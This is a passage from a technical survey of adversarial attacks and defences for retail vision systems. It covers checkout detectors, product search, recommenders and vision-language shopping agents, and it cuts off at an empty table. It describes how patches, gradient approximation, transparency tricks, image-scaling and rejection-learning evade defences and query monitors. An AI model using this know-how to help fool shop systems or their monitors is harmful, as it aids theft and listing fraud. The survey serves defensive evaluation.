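One likely reason is that transfer attacks often use ordinary models as surrogates. The perturbations then exploit faint patterns that a robust model has learned to ignore. An attacker who knew about the defence could prepare the image on a robust surrogate instead, so the 1.2% may not hold against an adaptive attack.

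Combining a robust model with an ordinary one seems to reduce this protection somewhat. In the same tests, a combined model resisted AutoAttack best but did worse than the other top models against black-box attacks. A shop that chose its model by AutoAttack score alone could therefore get less protection from the attackers it is most likely to face.

### Stickers, rotations and other untrained changes

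Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training. Wang and colleagues compared models trained only on perturbations with a limit on how much each pixel could change. They also attacked these models with perturbations that had a limit on the total change instead, so the attacker could change some pixels a lot and leave others alone.

The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In the middle column, the square root of the sum of squared changes is at most 2, and in the last column, the sum of absolute changes is at most 75.

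| Model | Each value limited to 4/255, as in training | Squared changes limited | Sum of changes limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL, largest model | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Larger-scale training helped against all three kinds of change, but even AdvXL misclassified more than half of the images in the last column. The changes in that column are the most like a sticker, because a total change of 75 is enough to turn 25 black pixels white.

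A real sticker can change far more than that. The patch that Liu and colleagues used on groceries covered 0.4% of the picture, or about 196 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. If it changed each colour value by half the range on average, the total change would be 294, nearly four times the limit in the test. A sticker has to stay in one place and work from many angles, which makes the attacker's task harder. Still, a good score against faint perturbations is weak evidence that a model can withstand a patch.

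Rotation also falls outside the training budget. Turning a bottle with a white label moves the label's edge, and pixels there may change from nearly black to nearly white. Ordinary training on photos of products at many angles deals with rotation more directly.

To prepare a checkout detector for stickers, the trainer would have to include patches in the inner step of adversarial training. The attack would need to search for both a good position and a good pattern. Trying five positions for each photo, with ten steps at each, would take 5 × 20 + 3 = 103 units of computation, about 34 times as much as ordinary training. The trainer would also have to decide which errors the patches should cause, since a patch that hides a bottle may look quite different from one that makes the detector mistake it for milk.

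The RobustBench scores above come from classifiers under faint perturbations, so they can't show how well such training would work on a detector. In the mock-store study by Na and colleagues, patches of random noise alone made detectors miss a third or more of the products. A shop could start by training its detector on products partly covered by plain stickers, hands and other goods. This might prevent many of those errors, and it is cheaper than adversarial training because it doesn't require generating attacks.

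### What happened when researchers trained a product search model

The most direct evidence from retail images comes from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), the group that moved eBay photos up and down search results. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, they adversarially trained search models on several datasets, including the eBay photos in Stanford Online Products.

Search models often learn from triplets: a query photo q, a photo p of the same product and a photo n of a different one. The triplet loss is

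L = max(0, β + d(q, p) − d(q, n))

where d is the distance between embeddings and β is a margin, set to 0.2. The loss is zero when the matching photo is closer to the query than the other photo by at least the margin.

Zhou and colleagues found that the standard form of adversarial training made the model collapse. This may be because the model can reduce its loss by giving every photo the same embedding, which makes it useless for search. For example, if an attack puts the matching photo at a distance of 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.4, the formula gives a loss of 0.7. If every photo has the same embedding, all distances are zero and the loss is only 0.2.

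Their remedy, the anti-collapse triplet, uses a more limited attack that perturbs p and n to bring their embeddings together. Training then pushes them apart again. If the attack succeeds completely, the two distances are equal and the loss is 0.2, the same as for a collapsed model, so collapsing is no longer an easy way to reduce the loss.

The table compares the results with ordinary training and with the group's earlier defence, which trained the model on photos perturbed to move their embeddings as far as possible. The attacker had full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The products to be raised started about halfway down the list, and the products to be lowered started near the top. The robustness score averages the results of ten attack tests, and 100 is best.

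| Training on eBay photos | Correct first result without attack | Position after raising | Position after lowering | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.9% | 0.1% | 99.3% | 4.0 |
| Earlier defence | 46.0% | 12.5% | 43.6% | 31.7 |
| Anti-collapse triplet | 47.5% | 24.1% | 10.5% | 50.8 |

In a list of 10,000 products, the attack moved a typical product to about 10th place when the model had ordinary training, but only to about 2,400th when it was trained with the anti-collapse triplet. That would make the attack nearly useless for a random query, though perhaps not when the search is for similar products.

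With adversarial training, about 15 fewer out of every 100 searches showed the right product first. A marketplace would probably lose more sales from that than from a few manipulated listings. The test used a small network, ResNet-18, and a larger one might lose less accuracy. It also covered search with listing photos, so its figures can't be used to predict how adversarial training would affect a grocery detector above a basket.

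### Keeping up with new products

A classifier with a fixed list of products must be retrained whenever the shop adds one. If ordinary training takes eight hours, adversarial training that takes nine times as long would take three days. For a shop whose range changes every week, the delay could be a bigger obstacle than the price of the computation.

An embedding model can take new products without retraining, and some of its robustness seems to carry over to them. Zhou and colleagues tested this with photos of bird species and car models that were absent from training. With ordinary training, the attack raised a photo almost to the top of the list. With anti-collapse triplet training, it raised bird photos only to 15.5% of the way down the list and car photos to 18.0%. But this training also reduced the share of correct first results without an attack, from 53.9% to 27.5% for birds and from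 62.5% to 43.4% for cars. A shop that added products without retraining would need to check the model's ordinary accuracy on them.

Another option is to train with a one-step attack, which takes about 5 units of computation instead of 23 but risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the one-step attack but suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed this way in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and the ResNet-18 models averaged 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

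Four runs is a small sample, since four successes in a row would happen about 6% of the time even if half of all runs still failed. The accuracy is more convincing, because a well-known fast method with a ResNet-18 scored 43.2% on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2020. A slower method with several attack steps still did better.

### Making the encoder of a vision-language model robust

A vision-language model uses an image encoder to convert each photo into input for its language part. The encoder is easy to attack. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) computed perturbations using only the encoders of four open models. These encoders held between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters. With a budget of about 13/255, at least 93% of the untargeted attacks changed the main content of the model's description. Targeted attacks succeeded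 between 2% and 41% of the time.

Robust CLIP tries to fix the encoder without retraining the language part. It adjusts the encoder's weights to minimise

max over δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖², with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where E₀ is the original encoder and E is the new one. Training pulls the embedding of an altered photo back to where the original encoder put the unaltered photo. It needs no labels, so a retailer could use its own product photos without annotating them. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) also cites Sim-CLIP, a later method that likewise adapts an existing encoder without labels.

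The embeddings need to stay close to the original ones because the language part of the model has learned to interpret those. *Dithering Defense* (2026) argues that adversarial training can't be applied to the fixed SigLIP encoder inside PaliGemma without retraining the entire model. This is a fair objection to training that changes the embeddings of ordinary photos. Robust CLIP is designed to avoid such changes, but its embeddings only approximate the originals, so the model may still lose some accuracy on ordinary photos.

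Adversarial training also gives only limited protection. In Qian and Kang's test on a shopping agent, Robust-CLIP reduced the success rate of the price attack from 82% to 58%. Retailers that use a commercial model through an API can't use Robust-CLIP because they have no access to the encoder's weights.

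## Does processing the image before recognition help?

Processing an image before recognition stops many attacks, but far fewer when the attacker expects it. Compression, blurring and similar steps take little computation and need no retraining, so a shop can add them to a model it didn't build. Reconstructing the image with a generative model protects better but takes longer, and tests with stronger attacks have shown that it protects less than the first results suggested.

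### How processing might remove a perturbation

An attacker tunes a perturbation to exact pixel values, so anything that changes those values may spoil it.

JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step, which is usually larger for fine patterns. Suppose the step for one pattern is 10 and its strength in the original photo is 42, which JPEG rounds to 40. If the attacker raises the strength to 44, the change disappears because 44 also rounds to 40, but if the attacker raises it to 47, the change grows from 5 to 10 because 47 rounds to 50.

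Reducing the colour depth rounds the pixel values. With 4 bits per colour instead of 8, only 16 values remain, spaced 17 apart. If an attacker raises a value from 100 to 108, rounding removes the change, since both round to 102. If the attacker raises it from 106 to 114, the rounded value moves from 102 to 119, more than twice the original change. If pixel values are spread evenly, rounding does not weaken such a perturbation on average, because a change of 8 crosses a rounding boundary 8 times in 17 and each crossing moves the value by 17, which gives an average change of 8.

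Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small neighbourhood, which removes isolated extremes. Resizing also mixes neighbouring pixels, and cropping shifts the picture so that each part of the perturbation reaches a different input of the network. Some defences randomly resize and reposition each image, so the attacker can't know exactly what the model will receive.

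All these steps can also remove details that the model needs, such as the small print that separates two flavours of the same crisps.

### Why the early defences failed

Some early results looked very good. Guo and colleagues tested five kinds of processing on ImageNet photos, and the best kept accuracy above 60% under attack. But the attacks needed a gradient, and colour-depth reduction rounds pixel values, which leaves no useful gradient. Between rounding boundaries, slightly changing a pixel value doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. At a boundary, the rounded value jumps and the gradient doesn't exist. An attack that computes the true gradient through the rounding therefore gets zeros and never changes the image, even if an image that fools the model lies well within its budget.

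Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get past this. The attacker runs the picture through the rounding step and the model as usual, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had left the picture unchanged:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Here g is the processing step and f is the model's loss. The approximation works because the processed picture is close to the original. Suppose the gradient at the rounded picture indicates that a pixel value of 106 should rise. Steps of 2 take it to 108 and then 110, which both still round to 102, so the model's input doesn't change. The next step takes it to 112, which rounds to 119. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps.

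When the processing is random, the attacker instead averages the gradient over many random sizes and positions. This method, called expectation over transformation, is also used to make stickers work from different camera angles. Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that randomly enlarges each picture and adds a border. They reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought that attacking a larger set of random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

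*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on hiding the model's gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training. Guo and colleagues had tested five kinds of image processing, and the best of them fell to 0% accuracy. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020), JPEG compression, colour-depth reduction and three other methods each left the model less than 5% accurate after 50 rounds of attack with an approximate gradient.

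A hidden gradient often shows up in a defence's own test results. If a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, or allowing larger changes to the image doesn't increase the success rate, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons.

### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes DiffPure, a defence that uses one to clean a picture before recognition. DiffPure first adds random noise:

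x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise

Here x′ is the altered picture, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to hide the perturbation, and the diffusion model is meant to fill in details typical of real photos. The DiffPure paper proves that adding noise makes clean and altered pictures statistically more alike. But too much noise also hides the product, so the amount has to be a compromise.

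On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with a standard classifier was 89.0% accurate on unaltered pictures and 70.6% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, the figures were 67.8% and 40.9%. These results were better than those of comparable adversarially trained models at the time, and DiffPure didn't require retraining the classifier.

Testing such a defence properly is difficult because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that the gradient can shrink to nothing or explode on the way. The DiffPure test saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps instead of storing them but can give inaccurate gradients. Treating the processing step as if it did nothing, which worked against JPEG, is less effective here because, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized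 Defenses* (2026) explains, compression and blurring barely change an ordinary picture, while a diffusion model changes its structure noticeably.

Lee and Kim (2023) describe a better attack in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Where the full purifier needed too much memory, they computed the gradient through a version with fewer denoising steps. They also averaged over random runs. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. DISCO also cleans pictures with a neural network but isn't a diffusion model.

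| Defence | Attack that treats the defence as doing nothing | Attack with a gradient through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

DiffPure still has some effect, with 46.8% robust accuracy, but that is far below the 70.6% first reported and the 75.3% of the best adversarially trained model on the same benchmark. The tests also take so much computation that the DiffPure paper, Lee and Kim, and *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, all measure robust accuracy on only 512 pictures. Sampling alone could therefore shift a result near 50% by about four points.

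In 2025 Kassis and colleagues introduced DiffBreak, an attack designed for purifiers. It makes smooth, broad changes that resemble natural variation, so the denoiser tends to leave them in place. According to *TARO* (2026), two standard purifiers were 0.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 under this attack, while TARO's own purifier was substantially more accurate. DiffBreak limits how different the picture looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so the 0.0% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

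These attacks take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one that cut accuracy to an average of 28.1% but could process only 16 pictures a day on an A100, a data-centre processor. This would deter someone who wanted to alter a whole catalogue, but a seller with one valuable listing would need only about 90 minutes of rented computing time.

### Purifiers and compression on a shopping page

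The most relevant test for retail is by Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They gave a shopping agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, a page with five products and asked it to find a particular one. The attacker had a copy of the model and altered the photo of one of the other products so the agent would choose it. Each pixel value could change by up to 64/255, which is easily visible, but people could still recognise the products. The attacker also optimised some of the perturbations to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur.

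The table shows how often the agent chose the right product on 60 attacked pages, and how much each method reduced its accuracy on unaltered pages, where the undefended agent was right about 93% of the time. DC-4 is a diffusion purifier with four denoising steps, and DC-4+ is a version that adds more noise to most of the page.

| Processing | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence | Loss on unaltered pages |
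|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 3.0 points |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% | 3.4 points |
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 3.0 points |
| DC-4+ | 89.2% | 80.8% | 5.3 points |

Purification worked much better than compression in both columns, with a similar loss of ordinary accuracy. A stronger attack could lower the 80.8% for DC-4+, as happened with DiffPure, and Lin and colleagues describe their results against informed attackers as upper bounds. However, the attacker optimised the photo on the exact page that the agent would see, which a real seller can't do.

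Where a purifier is practical depends on how long it takes to run. On an H100, a fast data-centre processor, DC-4 took 1.05 seconds to make one purified copy of the page. The agent combined the results from four copies, so each page took about four seconds. With the 200 denoising steps of the original version, each copy took 46 seconds. Both are too slow for a checkout camera that films 30 frames per second, but a marketplace could purify each photo once, when the seller uploads it.

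Accuracy also depends on the image size at which the purifier works. Many purifiers first shrink the picture to 256 × 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model was trained on. In a test with questions about text in photos, shrinking and purification together lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. DC-4 processed the photos at full size in overlapping tiles and lost only 4.0 points, but it needed 20 copies of each photo, which took about 28 seconds. A shop that has to distinguish 500 ml products from 750 ml ones would need the slower method.

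### Commercial vision-language models

Jia and colleagues tested six kinds of processing against IAU-FOA, their attack that makes a commercial model describe a different picture. The table gives the attack's average success rates on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 100 pairs of pictures per model. Total variation minimisation rebuilds the picture with smoother areas. ComDefend and DISCO are learned methods for cleaning pictures.

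| Processing | M-Attack-v2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 80.3% |
| Colour depth of 4 bits | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Total variation minimisation | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 34.3% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 58.7% |

None of the six preprocessing defences stopped even half of the IAU-FOA attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. DISCO did best, but a simple median filter did almost as well, and slightly better than ComDefend. Lee and Kim had already reduced DISCO's effectiveness to zero on CIFAR-10 with an attack designed for it, and the same could happen here if the attacker included DISCO in the optimisation.

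These figures may also overstate the benefit for a shop, because an attack counts as successful only if the model describes the attacker's target. If the model no longer identifies a filtered photo of a wine bottle as milk but calls it a vase, that counts as a successful defence even though the model has still misidentified the product.

*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) describes an attack that perturbs both an image and its accompanying text. The paper reports that the attack withstood JPEG compression, random resizing and diffusion purification better than earlier attacks did. It also measures how similar the answers of LLaVA, an open model, were to the attacker's target sentence. The similarity score was about 0.42 without an attack, 0.68 with only the text altered and 0.87 with the full attack. In that test, a filter that completely removed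 the image perturbation would have undone less than half of the attack's effect.

### Reconstructing photos for a recommender

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, trained a network to turn altered product photos back into clean ones. It learns from pairs of clean and altered photos, and its loss compares both the pixels and the features that ResNet-50 extracts from them. A shop can put the trained network in front of an existing recommender without changing the recommender.

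The test used men's clothing from Amazon. For each user, the recommender ranked one product the user had chosen against 100 random ones. The attacks altered photos by up to 16/255 to push the chosen product down the ranking. The table shows how often that product stayed in the top ten.

| Photos | No defence | Reconstruction | Reconstruction and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 42.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
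| One-step attack | 2.9% | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| Many-step attack | 0.0% | 8.9% | 27.2% |

The network undid almost all the damage from the one-step attack, which produced most of its training examples, but did much worse against the many-step attack. Random resizing helped, and the defence barely affected recognition of unaltered photos.

A seller is more likely to want to promote a product than to demote one. In a separate test, a many-step promotion attack raised the recommender's scores for the seller's products by an average of 7.4, and reconstruction reduced the increase to 1.0. But the reconstruction network is a neural network, so an attacker with a copy could compute the gradient through it and average over the random sizes. These results are best read as evidence of protection against sellers who don't know about the defence.

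### What cheap processing is still worth

Few sellers know exactly how a marketplace processes images, and many attackers don't plan for it at all. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary encoding and resizing greatly weakened two well-known query attacks. In tests on shopping agents, compression stopped most PRAC attacks until the attacker prepared for it, but it barely affected PriceBlind attacks.

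Lin and colleagues also measured how much guessing the processing helps the attacker. They altered photos containing text by at most 8/255 and compressed them at JPEG quality 20. The model's accuracy was 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities from 60 to 95, and 57.1% when the attacker had also prepared for lower qualities. With no processing, accuracy was only 22.8%, so strong compression still helped against an attacker who had guessed roughly right.

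Printed stickers are a different problem. Attackers already design them to survive printing and filming, so a mild filter should make little difference.

### When people and models see different pictures

Processing can also create a weakness. Some image formats, such as PNG, store a fourth number for each pixel, the alpha channel, which sets how opaque the pixel is. A browser uses it to blend the picture with the page behind it:

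seen = A · stored + (1 − A) · background

where A is the opacity, from 0 to 1. Many models ignore the alpha channel and read only the stored colours. Xia and Chen, in *AlphaDog* (2025), found that 98 of 100 vision models and services did this, including 18 of 20 commercial ones.

An attacker can therefore store one picture for the model and choose the opacity so that people see another. On a white page, where white is 1 and black is 0, the required opacity is

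A = (1 − seen) / (1 − stored)

For the model to read a dark grey of 0.2 where people see a light grey of 0.6, A must be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The attack needs no gradient, surrogate model or queries, and generating an image took about 13 milliseconds on a laptop. In one example, people saw a photo of Joe Biden, but Amazon Rekognition identified Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence. Every attack succeeded on systems that accepted the file format.

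The trick works only in the grey parts of an image, because one opacity value can't control three colours separately. The hidden picture must also be darker than the visible one, and it may show through on a page that isn't white. A checkout camera isn't affected because it doesn't record transparency, but a seller could try the trick with a photo of a grey object such as a silver watch. Google, Amazon and Microsoft told Xia and Chen that they were working on the problem, so some of these services may have fixed it since.

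Xia and Chen propose a detector that compares the brightness of the stored picture with its appearance against 256 shades of grey. It correctly sorted 1,000 attack images and 1,000 ordinary ones, although any ordinary image without transparency would have passed automatically. More simply, a marketplace can blend every upload with a fixed background on arrival, discard the alpha channel, and use the resulting file for the model, the moderators and the shoppers. Blending only inside the model isn't enough, because an attacker who knows the model's background colour can design the image around it.

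Image-scaling attacks exploit the resizing step. Xiao et al. and Quiring et al. showed how to hide a small picture inside a larger one so that it appears only after shrinking. For example, a program might shrink a photo from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of about 20. An attacker who changes only those pixels, 5% of the total, controls the model's entire input, while a person looking at the full photo sees the original with some faint specks.

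The attacker has to know or discover the resizing method and ratio, and Xia and Chen note that cropping or filtering can spoil the attack. Averaging all the pixels in each block should also weaken it, because turning one white pixel in 20 black would then darken the result by only 5%. Moderators should also check the shrunken picture, since the model receives that version.

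## Can attacks be detected, or their damage limited?

In a test with a smart cart, a detector called X-Detect caught 85% to 92% of the stickers that had fooled the cart's product model. Other software can spot an attacker who sends many near-identical pictures. Some defences have a mathematical guarantee, but only against small changes or small patches. A scale, a barcode or an attendant can catch errors that a sticker causes in the camera system, but the main checkout experiments did not include these checks.

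### A detector built for smart carts

Hofman and colleagues designed X-Detect on the assumption that a patch works only under the conditions its maker prepared for. X-Detect changes those conditions in two ways, then compares the new labels with the label from the cart's own model. If the labels differ, it raises an alert.

One part of X-Detect cuts the main object out of the picture and picks out key points, which are small details that remain recognisable after blurring. It matches these with key points in ten reference photos of each product, then chooses the label by a vote among the seven best-matching photos. A sticker hides some of the key points on a wine bottle, but the rest of the bottle should still match wine better than milk. A shop can add a product to this part by supplying reference photos, without any training.

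The other part of the defense leaves the cart's model unchanged. It makes blurred, sharpened, darkened, noisy or slightly restyled copies of the image, runs the model on each copy, and adds up the probabilities for each product. A patch tuned to the original image may fail on most of the copies.

Either part can work alone. The voting version combines the probabilities from both. The two-step version checks the processed copies first and uses key-point matching only if the copies disagree with the cart's model, which saves time.

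For the physical test, the researchers fitted a shopping cart with two webcams and trained detectors on 20 supermarket products. They made 17 patches and recorded 1,700 videos of expensive products with a patch going into the cart, and another 1,700 without a patch. An attack succeeded if the model still found the product but labeled it as a cheap one. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

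| What the attacker knew about the model | Attacks that fooled the model | Of these, caught by the voting version | Attacks that fooled the model and escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 80% | 92% | 6% |
| Everything except the weights | 74% | 88% | 9% |
| Only the type of algorithm | 33% | 85% | 5% |
| Nothing | 28% | 85% | 4% |

Attackers without access to the model failed most of the time even without X-Detect. Those with full knowledge of it succeeded 80% of the time, far above the 10.1% that Na and colleagues measured for printed altering patches on snacks. The difference may be partly because Hofman and colleagues could count any label from a group of cheap products as a success, while Na and colleagues required one particular product.

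The next table compares the versions of X-Detect with two earlier detectors. Ad-YOLO adds a class for patches to the product detector. Segment and Complete uses a separate network to find and erase the patch. "Known model" means the attacker had the weights, and "unrelated models" means the attacker knew nothing about the target.

| Detector | Caught, known model | False alarms, known model | Caught, unrelated models | False alarms, unrelated models |
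|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO | 13% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Segment and Complete | 40% | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| X-Detect, key points only | 98% | 30% | 95% | 31% |
| X-Detect, processed copies only | 89% | 7% | 77% | 7% |
| X-Detect, voting | 92% | 0% | 85% | 4% |
| X-Detect, two steps | 88% | 0% | 75% | 2% |

Key-point matching alone caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged almost a third of legitimate purchases. Combining the two parts removed most of these false alarms but missed a few more attacks.

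Hofman and colleagues implemented Ad-YOLO and Segment and Complete themselves. Both learn from example patches, so they were at a disadvantage against new ones. Their low scores show that these two detectors adapted poorly to this cart, but others of this kind might do better.

### How well do X-Detect's claims hold up?

According to the study's summary, X-Detect raises no false alarms, but the results show a 4% false-alarm rate for the voting version on unrelated models. In later digital tests with YOLOv8, a newer detector, the voting version raised false alarms on 15% of ordinary pictures from one collection and about 5% from another. Even a few percent would matter in a shop, because nearly all the people stopped would be honest.

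The claim that informed attackers can't evade X-Detect is even weaker. Hofman and colleagues added X-Detect's exact settings to the attack, but the optimisation never produced a working patch. The defence may be strong, or the attack may have been poor, because counting matched key points gives an attacker no smooth gradient to follow. Rounding steps caused a similar problem in earlier tests, making defences look stronger than they were.

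They then made the problem easier by preparing patches for weaker blur and noise than X-Detect used. The voting version caught 92% to 96% of the patches that fooled the model, but this is little evidence of how well it would detect patches prepared for its full blur and noise. A better test would be an attack that replaced key-point matching with a smooth approximation.

The physical test also covered only altering attacks, in which the model still detects the product. Hiding attacks worked much more often in the mock store, and they leave X-Detect with no label to compare because the model detects no product. A shop could raise an alert whenever the component that cuts out objects finds something the model missed, but that rule would need its own test.

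Hofman and colleagues expect a thief who repeats the trick to be caught quickly. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of going undetected, three thefts in a row would all go undetected only 0.3% of the time. The attempts probably aren't independent, because a sticker that works once on a certain bottle is likely to work on it again.

X-Detect took about 0.4 seconds per video, which seems fast enough for a cart. It can also show staff which key points matched which reference photo, so they can check the reason for an alert before accusing anyone.

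### Software that looks for the patch itself

The most thorough comparison of patch defences, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), concerns people rather than groceries. It tested 11 defences on 94,000 pictures with 94 kinds of patch, most of them meant to hide a person from a detector. The table gives average precision from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The middle column averages results for 11 detectors, and the last column covers one kind of patch with a natural-looking design.

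| Defence | All hiding patches | Natural-looking patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9 | 73.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 75.5 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 81.3 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 83.2 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 80.5 |

NAPGuard trains a separate detector to find adversarial patches, PAD looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings, and NutNet looks for areas unlike those in ordinary pictures. All three undid much of the damage the patches caused. Natural-looking patches, which in a shop might resemble promotional stickers, were harder to find but did much less harm even without a defence.

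PAD, a defense that finds and erases adversarial patches, took about 30 seconds per picture, which is too long for a checkout. It also did worse with printed patches because it sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them. Grocery packaging is full of dense print and bright logos, so a patch detector might mistake it for a patch too.

The choice of training examples matters a great deal. When Zheng and colleagues retrained Segment and Complete on their larger collection, its score against a kind of patch missing from that collection rose from 4.2 to 71.3. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also describes the lack of patch datasets as a significant obstacle to better defences. *SpaNN* (2025) looks for several patches in a scene at once by trying many thresholds for what counts as a suspicious area instead of just one.

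Attackers who know about a patch detector can often evade it. Zheng and colleagues easily bypassed Segment and Complete. PAD held up better, but they attributed this to its complex design, which makes gradients hard to optimise. PAD's result therefore calls for the same caution as X-Detect's.

Larger patterns are harder to defend against. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people turning around in them. The clothes hid the wearer from an undefended detector in 96% of frames, and from nine defended versions, including those using NAPGuard and Segment and Complete, in more than 64%. The researchers had optimised the pattern against several of the defended models.

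The grocery equivalent would be a printed sleeve around the whole bottle. That would attract more attention than a small sticker, and a bottle whose label is hidden hardly counts as an adversarial example, since a person can't read the label either.

### Watching for near-identical pictures

Query attacks submit many near-identical pictures. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting these attacks from each account's history of queries instead of judging each picture alone. An attacker can avoid this by opening more accounts.

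*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each new picture with recent pictures from all accounts. Comparing millions of pictures pixel by pixel would take too long, so Blacklight gives each one a fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values, divides the picture into segments and computes a short code, called a hash, for each segment. Rounding removes many of the small changes between versions of the same photo, so those versions share many hashes. The service rejects a picture if its fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one.

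The attacks normally needed thousands of queries to succeed, but Blacklight detected most of them within two to six. When the service rejected every picture that Blacklight flagged, none of the attacks succeeded.

Later work overturned that result. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) pointed out that each rejection gives the attacker information about how similar queries must be for the monitor to reject them. By learning from the rejections and making their queries less similar, they raised attack success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, against Blacklight and three other monitors.

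A monitor could respond by flagging pictures that are less similar to one another, but it would then reject more honest customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off. Shops would face it often, because a seller may upload the same shirt in eight colours, and a camera above a quiet aisle produces thousands of nearly identical frames.

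*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reduces such false alarms by adding a second check, on how the service's scores change over time. An attacker bases each picture on the service's answers to earlier ones, so the scores follow a pattern. Ordinary camera frames may look alike without producing that pattern. The monitor detected up to 100% of attacks with at most 6% false alarms, compared with up to 42% for an earlier monitor. It also detected the attack by Feng and colleagues, but that attack predates the check on scores and wasn't designed to evade it.

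None of these monitors would detect a transfer attack. If a shop buys its image recognition from an outside provider, the shop's own monitor may not detect a query attack either, because the attacker can open an account with that provider and prepare the picture there. The provider therefore has to run the monitor.

### A guarantee against faint perturbations

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The proof doesn't show that the answer is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and for which the proof holds.

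Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee against faint perturbations. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small perturbation can't shift the vote much, because the noise covers a wide range of pictures around both the original and the altered version. The label is certain to stay the same for any perturbation with a length below

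R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two most likely labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a noisy photo of a bottle comes out as wine 90% of the time and as milk 10% of the time. Then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

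*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before classification, and trained the classifier on the cleaning errors that confused it most. The table gives the resulting certified accuracy on ImageNet. The last column converts each length into the largest change that could be made to every value in a 224 × 224 picture at once, on the scale from 0 to 255.

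| Length of perturbation | Certified accuracy | Equal change to every value |
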